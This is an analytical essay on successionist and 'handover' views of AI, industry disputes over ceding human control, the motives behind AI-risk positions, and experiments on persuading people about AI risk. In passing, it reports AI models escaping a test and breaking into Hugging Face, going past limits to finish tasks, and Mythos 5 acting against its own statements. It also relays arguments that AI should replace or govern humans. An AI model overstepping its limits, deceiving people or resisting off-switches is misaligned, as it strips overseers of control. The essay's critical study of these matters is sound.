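Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in 2025, also compares AIs to children. He asked the writer David A. Price whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Price asks whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton replies that he doesn't think there is "anything sacred about human DNA". Price calls people with this outlook the "cheerful apocalyptics",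 as Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

The question about the button is easy to answer for children because they can't threaten the whole species. But parents restrain a toddler who is about to hurt a baby, and the police restrain grown children who attack people. A person can love a child, or respect an AI, and still want somebody to be able to stop them.

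Sigal Samuel's Vox essay *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) traces how the idea that AI should replace humanity has recently spread among technologists. By her account, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015 for disagreeing with him that people should let digital minds take over. Guillaume Verdon launched effective accelerationism in 2022. He describes it as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems and wants people to develop AI as fast as possible.

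In September 2025 Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium in New York on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. The organiser, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He thought people should perhaps let AI carry the flame if it could do so much further and feel kinds of bliss that people can't imagine. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

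Samuel says this is no longer a fringe view, and notes that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Attendance is weak evidence of how common the view is, since people also go to events out of curiosity or to disagree. One speaker, the former member of Congress Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to be a tool. Samuel also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told Verdon online "you cannot outaccelerate me", which sounds more like a joke than agreement.

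Samuel's main objection to the successionists is that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. Successionists can answer that a conscious AI would be someone too, and that its life would be valuable to it. This is a good reason to treat such an AI well, but a poor reason for people to die to make room for it, just as a family doesn't owe its house to a larger and happier family. Samuel concedes that defenders of humanity have no good account of which changes to the species they would welcome. She thinks it isn't enough to preserve people as they are, because people have always been changing.

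In an appendix, Kulveit gives his own objections, starting with the point that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would need force or trickery to get their way. He adds that humanity could become much wiser before it made a choice it can't reverse. He also accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that people might some day reasonably choose a successor, then concluding that whichever successor arrives first will be good. Critics of AI safety complain of a similar slide from "possible" to "likely".

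Faggella wants a "worthy" successor, and a superintelligence that felt nothing and cared only about paperclips would put the flame out. His hope depends on AI being conscious and having good goals, whether those goals come with intelligence or engineers manage to supply them. A successionist who accepts the independence view has a strong reason to want slow, careful work on those goals, which is hard to reconcile with Verdon's wish for speed.

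### Handing over decisions

Someone can want AI to run the world without wanting humanity to end. In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, discussed what he calls the "silent consensus", the industry's expectation that AI will replace people as the main force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

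Ball expanded the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, which OpenAI published in November, though he says it gives only his own views. He imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than people can. If human managers only slow the business down, competition will push them to give up control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) had made much the same argument about states and culture as well as markets. It argues that all three have served human interests because they needed human participation, and that they may stop doing so once machines can replace people.

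Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a big AI lab who expects a hopefully benevolent "AI God" to rule everyone permanently. He told her that he didn't prefer this outcome, but that he saw no other option and was more afraid that everyone would die. His view may relieve him of responsibility, since nobody can blame him for failing to prevent the inevitable, though it doesn't make him a hero or promise a good future.

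The argument became public on 25 November, when Axios published Madison Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026), which reported on opinion inside Anthropic. Her sources said that some employees agree humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people have little reason to keep driving once statistics show that a machine drives more safely. Mills also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, and in 2024 that AI systems would lead research and give orders to human researchers. She noted that he wants people to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

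Other executives had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Altman said earlier that month that it was a "terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in return for all their control over the future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

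Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a statement that NDTV Profit quotes at length in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compares government by AI with autocracy, whose defenders have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but says that even if it is true, nobody should give up self-determination for efficiency. He also said that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, but Axios stood by its report.

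Amodei's distinction is reasonable, because a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go. It helps less with Ball's imaginary company, which hands over one task at a time, each for a good reason, until nobody in it decides anything important. Amodei partly accepts this, and said that Anthropic didn't expect it to be safe for Claude models to build their successors without human supervision, but he didn't say where the line should be. Anthropic reported in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes a more basic complaint, that the public never got to vote on whether companies should build such machines.

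Nearly everyone in this dispute had something to gain. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" while defending a company that had gone public a week earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* says that what Axios attributed to "top AI executives" was largely a line that OpenAI often puts out. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects that Ball's remedies would restrict knowledge of AI to a few companies, presumably including his employer. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of a handover feeds the public backlash against their industry. These interests help explain the timing and tone of the dispute, but they don't settle whether a handover would be wise, or whether Mowshowitz is right that the companies that reject it have no better plan.

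### Comforts of the three views

Kulveit's method applies to the human-uniqueness view with little adjustment. Someone who believes machines will never match people has no need to grieve over becoming obsolete, and experiments on identity threat suggest that some people respond defensively to capable AI. The belief also has practical uses. A radiologist who is sure AI will never do her job sees no need to retrain, and a company can sell AI more easily if its customers see it as a tool that leaves them in charge.

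Amjad Masad runs Replit, a company that uses Anthropic's models to help businesses write software. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* quotes his prediction that AI agents won't be much better than humans, because bottlenecks will take years to solve. This belief is convenient for Masad, since a superintelligence might have no use for Replit or its customers. But his job also gives him relevant knowledge, because he watches AI agents work every day. Kulveit, who wants people to defend humanity, warns them against relying on this comforting belief, because he expects any defence based on denying what AI can do to fail as AI improves.

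The shared-values view may be the most convenient of the three for AI companies. If greater intelligence brings better values, making AI more capable also makes it safer, and nobody has to slow down. The engineer with five worries could drop most of them, because she would be helping to create someone wiser than herself. The view also flatters clever people by implying that they are probably good.

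Social pressure works in the same direction. Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises an interview in which the writer Jasmine Sun said that "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, while building something disruptive earns admiration. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known online as roon, who says that believing in powerful AI early has been the best predictor of success for decades. Enthusiasm about AI doesn't require the shared-values view, but enthusiasts have little reason to question it.

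The independence view removes a reason to expect AI to be kind, but one reader of Kulveit's post wondered whether expecting disaster might be comfortable. Further bad news hurts less, and someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed doesn't have to believe that its survival depends on his own efforts. Another reader mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy feeling that they have a secret, high-stakes insight. The view can also make safety research seem like the most important work in the world, which probably appeals to safety researchers.

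Warnings about AI can also serve business interests. Some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating the dangers to improve Anthropic's reputation and sales. He replied in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that people can verify some of his claims now, while others depend on the future.

Among people who work on AI safety, accepting the independence view is also a sign of membership. Few of the experts in Field's survey knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, so someone who uses it correctly shows that they have read the right things. A newcomer who questions the orthogonality thesis may look as though they haven't, which discourages open doubt. The wider argument has become more tribal too. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* describes a philosophical question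 that has split people into "increasingly entrenched rival factions".

Some people move between the factions. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, had become more relaxed by mid-2025, and said in September 2026 that it might be time to slow down. The last change came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in could have changed his mind or just made a relaxed attitude harder to defend in public, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

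### Ngo's objection

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the replies to Kulveit's post that a similar analysis would fit AI safety. He called the post an example of the AI safety movement developing a new weapon against its enemies, namely explanations of why they hold their beliefs. He also thought it bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments. Ngo would have preferred three posts, the first explaining how ideologies spread in terms both sides could accept, the second arguing against successionism and the third explaining its appeal.

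Another reader strongly disagreed, arguing that people in the AI industry who want to replace the human race are dangerous and that the post shows how someone becomes one of them. This is a fair defence of Kulveit's purpose. A description of how people drift into a belief at work can help someone who fears doing the same, much as a warning about how colleagues became gamblers can help a new casino employee.

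Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of belief in doom, and had notes on it. He defended using a real case because readers who get only the abstract theory don't see the point, but he accepted that he could have used several. His impression is that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost regardless of the ideology. If he is right, that strengthens Ngo's case, because a technique that weakens true beliefs as readily as false ones doesn't help readers tell them apart, and it gives an unfair advantage to whoever uses it first on an opponent.

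He also told a reader that hardly any philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes, and that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position on such difficult subjects. That may justify suspicion of the arguments, but it doesn't identify the mistakes in them. Some philosophers do come close to the view by argument alone. Dung argues from moral realism that we probably ought not to resist if morality required our extinction, and his position doesn't obviously serve an AI company.

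### Motives and evidence

A person's motives can affect how strongly their statements count as evidence. Suppose a woman thinks a company's new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The chief executive has a product to sell, so she expects him to call the model safe 95% of the time if it is safe and 90% of the time if it isn't. When he calls it safe, her confidence that it is safe should rise only from 50% to about 51%, since 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51. His motive doesn't make the model less safe, but it makes his assurance very weak evidence.

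Now suppose an engineer gives up a well-paid job to warn that the model is unsafe. The woman thinks an engineer would do this 10% of the time if the model were unsafe and 1% of the time if it were safe. Her confidence that it is unsafe should rise from 50% to about 91%. Coxon's resignation is closer to this case, though people who resign in protest can gain admirers as well as lose pay. The figures would change if admiration were a strong motive.

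People's interests matter when they ask others to trust them, but much less when they give an argument or result that others can check. OpenAI had a commercial interest in announcing its Navier–Stokes proof, but the proof would be equally sound if a rival had published it. Similarly, the independence view doesn't become less plausible because safety researchers' salaries depend on people worrying about AI, and the moral-discovery argument has the same gaps whether or not its defender is an investor.

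Arguments about what a superintelligence would want are much harder to check than proofs, so people can more easily believe what suits them. Knowing about motives is therefore useful. If the engineer notices that her favourite argument also makes her a hero, she has a reason to reread the best replies to it and to ask colleagues who would gain nothing if it were true. She may still conclude that the argument is sound.

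## What happens when people are given the arguments

Most people hear the case for any of the three views in a podcast, a news story or an argument at dinner, usually in a few minutes, rather than from a philosopher. Several groups have tested how people react to short cases for worrying about AI, and most of the researchers were worried about AI themselves. They measured how likely people think a disaster is, which message people find most compelling, or what people would do about it. None measured whether anyone gave up the human uniqueness, shared values or independence view, so the results bear on those views only indirectly.

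### Ten arguments and one about music

Katja Grace, who disputed Hanson's comparison of AIs with children, and Nathan Young wrote up ten arguments that AI threatens humanity and tested them on Americans. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four rounds with about 570 people, 500 of them in the main round. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

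The results of the first round confused Grace and Young. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it, and people often lowered it while calling the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young now attribute this to the counterarguments they had printed under each argument. For example, one argument in the list AI Impacts published is that a cleverer "species" will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. The objection under it is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't obviously dominated them.

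When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If roughly 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 15.

One reader thought it embarrassing for humans that a few counterarguments could reverse the effect. But people who become less worried after hearing both sides may be reasoning well. Or any list of objections, however weak, may make a claim look shaky. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, because Grace and Young never tried deliberately bad counterarguments. They also compared separate rounds, instead of randomly assigning people in one round to see the counterarguments or not.

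One of the eleven arguments was a deliberately irrelevant control. It was presented, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although only two others did less to raise their estimates of the risk. A high rating may therefore mean that a text was clear or pleasant to read, not that it was persuasive. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

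The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. People using a slider changed their estimates more, both up and down, than those who typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. Those who pressed buttons gave lower estimates from the start, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem normal. Across all three methods, the average starting estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. A rise of 1.3 points is small compared with that gap.

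Arguments about human activity getting out of hand raised estimates most. One was that people who agree on most things today might do what others find catastrophic if AI gave them far more power. The others were that AI would help people develop dangerous technologies, and that events would move too fast for human choices to matter. Arguments about AI as a new species, or as a capable agent with bad goals, raised estimates less. Defenders of the independence view usually have the capable agent in mind, so the ranking is discouraging for them. But only about 45 people read each argument, so if a third of them changed their estimates, its rank depended on about 15 people.

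The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners use it constantly. Participants read that experts put a substantial chance on human extinction, with 5% given as an example. Another reader pointed out that many participants had started with a higher number and may have moved towards the experts' figure. Someone who guesses 11% and learns that experts say 5% has a good reason to lower their guess.

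AI experts were no easier to persuade. Field gave each of them one of four short articles: warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary news story about AI as a control. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but this could be due to chance, since only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each article. Readers found Russell's article the most plausible. Some objected to predictions that extended a graph into the future, and one compared them to expecting human-level intelligence as soon as a chip has as many transistors as the brain has neurons.

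### An evening at Harvard

A longer and livelier presentation had a clearer effect. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after.

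Participants chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, but the mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the middle of each range, rose only 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. A higher range was chosen the second time by 29 people and a lower one by 6, while 54 gave the same answer twice. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

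These people were unusual in having chosen to spend an evening on a book with a title about everyone dying. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered a similar question without the assumption about unimpeded companies, and their median answer was 5%. In a national poll that year, 70% of voters agreed with the statement about global priorities, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024.

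The audience chose to attend, so its high starting figures don't show what the public thinks. The change in answers during the evening has other weaknesses as evidence. There was no comparison group, such as an audience that heard an equally good speaker argue the opposite. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who answered the first survey didn't answer the second, so some who were unconvinced may have gone home. People may also have felt that a higher number was expected of them, though they answered anonymously. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the study.

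The results do show who moved. One person had heard nothing at all about the subject before, and the other 88 divided as follows.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
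| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew the arguments did not arrive with higher estimates than the newcomers, which counts against the obvious explanation that they had already taken the arguments into account. The evening may have raised the newcomers' estimates only until they heard some replies. This is a guess, because nobody surveyed the audience a month later.

Kestin had collected objections beforehand, and he asked Soares whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human data. This idea is part of the argument that AI will inherit our values. He and Soares suggest that the question may have influenced the experts more, but only two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to tell why.

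### Extinction, jobs and children

Campaigners usually care more about getting people to act than about changing what they believe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and the end of humanity. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times.

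Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst, coming last or second to last in most groups of respondents, though they came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. A single message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the scores for mental health.

This method gives only relative scores, so a message can rank last and still be persuasive. It also relies on people's judgments of what is compelling, which in Grace and Young's survey were a poor guide to changes in belief.

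Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and take little interest in dangers they can't connect with their own lives. The experiment didn't test any of these. Respondents may simply not have believed the messages about extinction, since only a minority of Americans accepted Yudkowsky's version of the claim in a YouGov poll. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper presents the experiment as confirming their earlier case for emphasizing everyday concerns. But they say that warnings of mortal danger are what moved them and their colleagues in AI safety, so they weren't favoring the kind of message that had persuaded them.

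A British experiment supports the same conclusion. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an online post by a technology founder, describes a randomised trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. It measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after each read about one kind of harm from AI. Environmental harms scored 100 on the group's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

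Jobs ranked first in America but only in the middle in Britain. The questions, as well as the countries, may explain the difference, since people can worry about something without thinking that a petition would help. In American focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

The same post mentions experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about the end of humanity made participants more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. So warnings about extinction seem to change what people think, even if they are not an effective way to recruit campaigners.

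Few researchers have worked on these questions. When Social Change Lab sought $52,750 for its experiments and related research, it wrote in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* that virtually no research existed on mobilising people around AI governance. Another project, described in Manifund's *Common Signals*, is still raising money for its first American test of messages and the people who deliver them.

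People who sign a petition because of messages about jobs or children also haven't taken a position on what an advanced AI would want, so their signatures don't show which of the three views they hold. A bookkeeper can fear for her job while believing that no machine will ever really think, and a father can keep his son away from chatbots while expecting a superintelligence to be wise.

### Executives' warnings and a real incident

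The most suggestive test, and the hardest to check, is a dial test, in which people listen to a script and turn a dial as their reaction changes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious is a messaging firm that partners with NPR on a monthly series of focus groups with swing voters.

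In July the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the script told the story of the OpenAI model that escaped from its test and broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, although Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July (Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*). Many were horrified, and Engagious reports that warnings about future dangers no longer struck people as fearmongering.

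Engagious gives no scores and no number of participants. NPR's *Even as anxieties grow under Trump, these swing voters aren't ready to back Democrats* (2026) reported on two of the firm's other groups, which had 12 voters in total, and warned that the counts weren't statistically significant. The August script had also changed in other ways, so the break-in may not fully explain the results. The script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe of themselves, and said that AI is dehumanising.

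Engagious also doesn't say who paid for its dial tests. It calls its techno-optimist script the "opposition" and describes its main finding as a compelling case for safety guardrails, so the client probably wanted regulation. The optimist script did badly. Participants didn't believe its promises about health, food and the economy, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But a client who wanted regulation might not have put much effort into that script. In a voter survey reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 32% agreed with Marc Andreessen that AI is quite possibly the best thing our civilisation has created and that developing it is a moral obligation, while 31% disagreed. This suggests that optimism has more support than the dial tests imply.

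Participants in the July groups supported six specific policies, such as a "kill switch" and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Their support evidently didn't depend on having a theory of what AI would want.

Events outside the focus groups fit the idea that incidents affect people's views of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the backlash against AI had mostly concerned tangible problems such as lost jobs, power bills and data centres. The Hugging Face break-in had already unsettled Washington when alarm about loss of life spread to both parties there in September. But Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had just made the news, so the break-in was at most part of the cause. Voters' views seem to have changed less. In *NPR special* (Lopez, Liasson and colleagues, 2026), a review of a year of swing-voter groups, concern about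 AI still appears alongside concern about data centres.

### Answering human uniqueness with a record

The August script suggests that people respond better to something that has happened than to a warning about what might. For someone who believes that only humans have general intelligence, the equivalent would be a list of things people said machines would never do, with the dates machines did them. Kasparov's "never" was proved wrong after eight years. Kestin and Soares also mention that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted.

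Such a list avoids the objection that Field's experts raised, because it doesn't extrapolate from a graph. It only gives the listener a reason to be less sure of the next claim that AI will never do something. To be fair, the list would also have to include mistakes in the other direction. The Americans who guessed in 2023 that general AI was two years away look premature, and a sceptic will know plenty of similar cases.

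Nobody has tested whether a list of this kind changes minds, and the experiments on identity threat offer mixed evidence. Santoro and Monin's results suggest that a listener might give up "machines can't reason" and fall back on "machines can't love", so the person making the argument would have to point out that an AI can be powerful without loving anyone. The small study by Jacobs and colleagues suggests that a demonstration might work better than a list.

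### Asking whether it knows or cares

The shared-values view often rests on evidence that AI understands people. A commenter on the AI Impacts list wrote that the argument about AI agents with bad goals was more compelling when understanding language seemed hard for machines. The commenter said that today's models have a sophisticated grasp of human motives because they learn from human writing and then work as assistants.

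The question "Does it know, or does it care?" is useful here because it helps locate the disagreement by separating two parts of the commenter's case. The first part, that a model understands human motives, doesn't show that it cares about people, since a fraudster understands those motives too. The second part is that working as an assistant might teach a model to care. The question doesn't rebut this part, which deserves a proper answer.

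No one has tested whether the question changes people's minds. The closest evidence is discouraging, since Myers and Everett's participants rated knowing and caring separately and still expected a smarter AI to gain both. But they weren't given an example of someone who knows without caring. A researcher could tell half the participants about a fraudster who understands his victims perfectly, tell the other half about an equally clever baker, and then ask both groups how much a smarter AI would care about people. The baker story is needed as a control because Grace and Young showed, with an argument about music, how easily any text can seem to have made a point.

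For people who think machines are different, the mismatch between Mythos 5's statements and its actions is a better example than the fraudster.

### A documented case in place of paperclips

The suggestion for people who defend the independence view is to describe a real incident instead of the usual paperclip story. Of the three suggestions, only this one has been tested directly, and only in part. Engagious replaced the names of three executives with an incident, but nobody seems to have compared an incident with the paperclip story. The August groups also judged whether catastrophe was plausible, not whether intelligence and goals can vary separately.

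The break-in at Hugging Face is a vivid example but easy to misdescribe. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that machines going rogue was the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem. A listener who is told that the AI rebelled and later hears Khlaaf or Jerry Kaplan may feel cheated and dismiss the rest of the argument too. An accurate account illustrates a narrower point, that a very capable system can recognise a limit and go past it to finish a task.

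No real incident can fully replace the paperclip story, because the story is about a mind far cleverer than ours, while every real case involves a system that people eventually understood and stopped. A speaker could use an incident to show that a skilled system can behave badly, then use the paperclip story, or the chess computer that never starts feeding the hungry, to explain why more skill wouldn't necessarily make a system behave well.

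Vivid cases can also make a harm seem more common than it is. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend stories of real harm partly because of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Such stories are therefore effective whether the harm is common or rare. Someone who describes Mythos 5's attacks should add that they happened in a minority of runs and that some other models attacked far less often.
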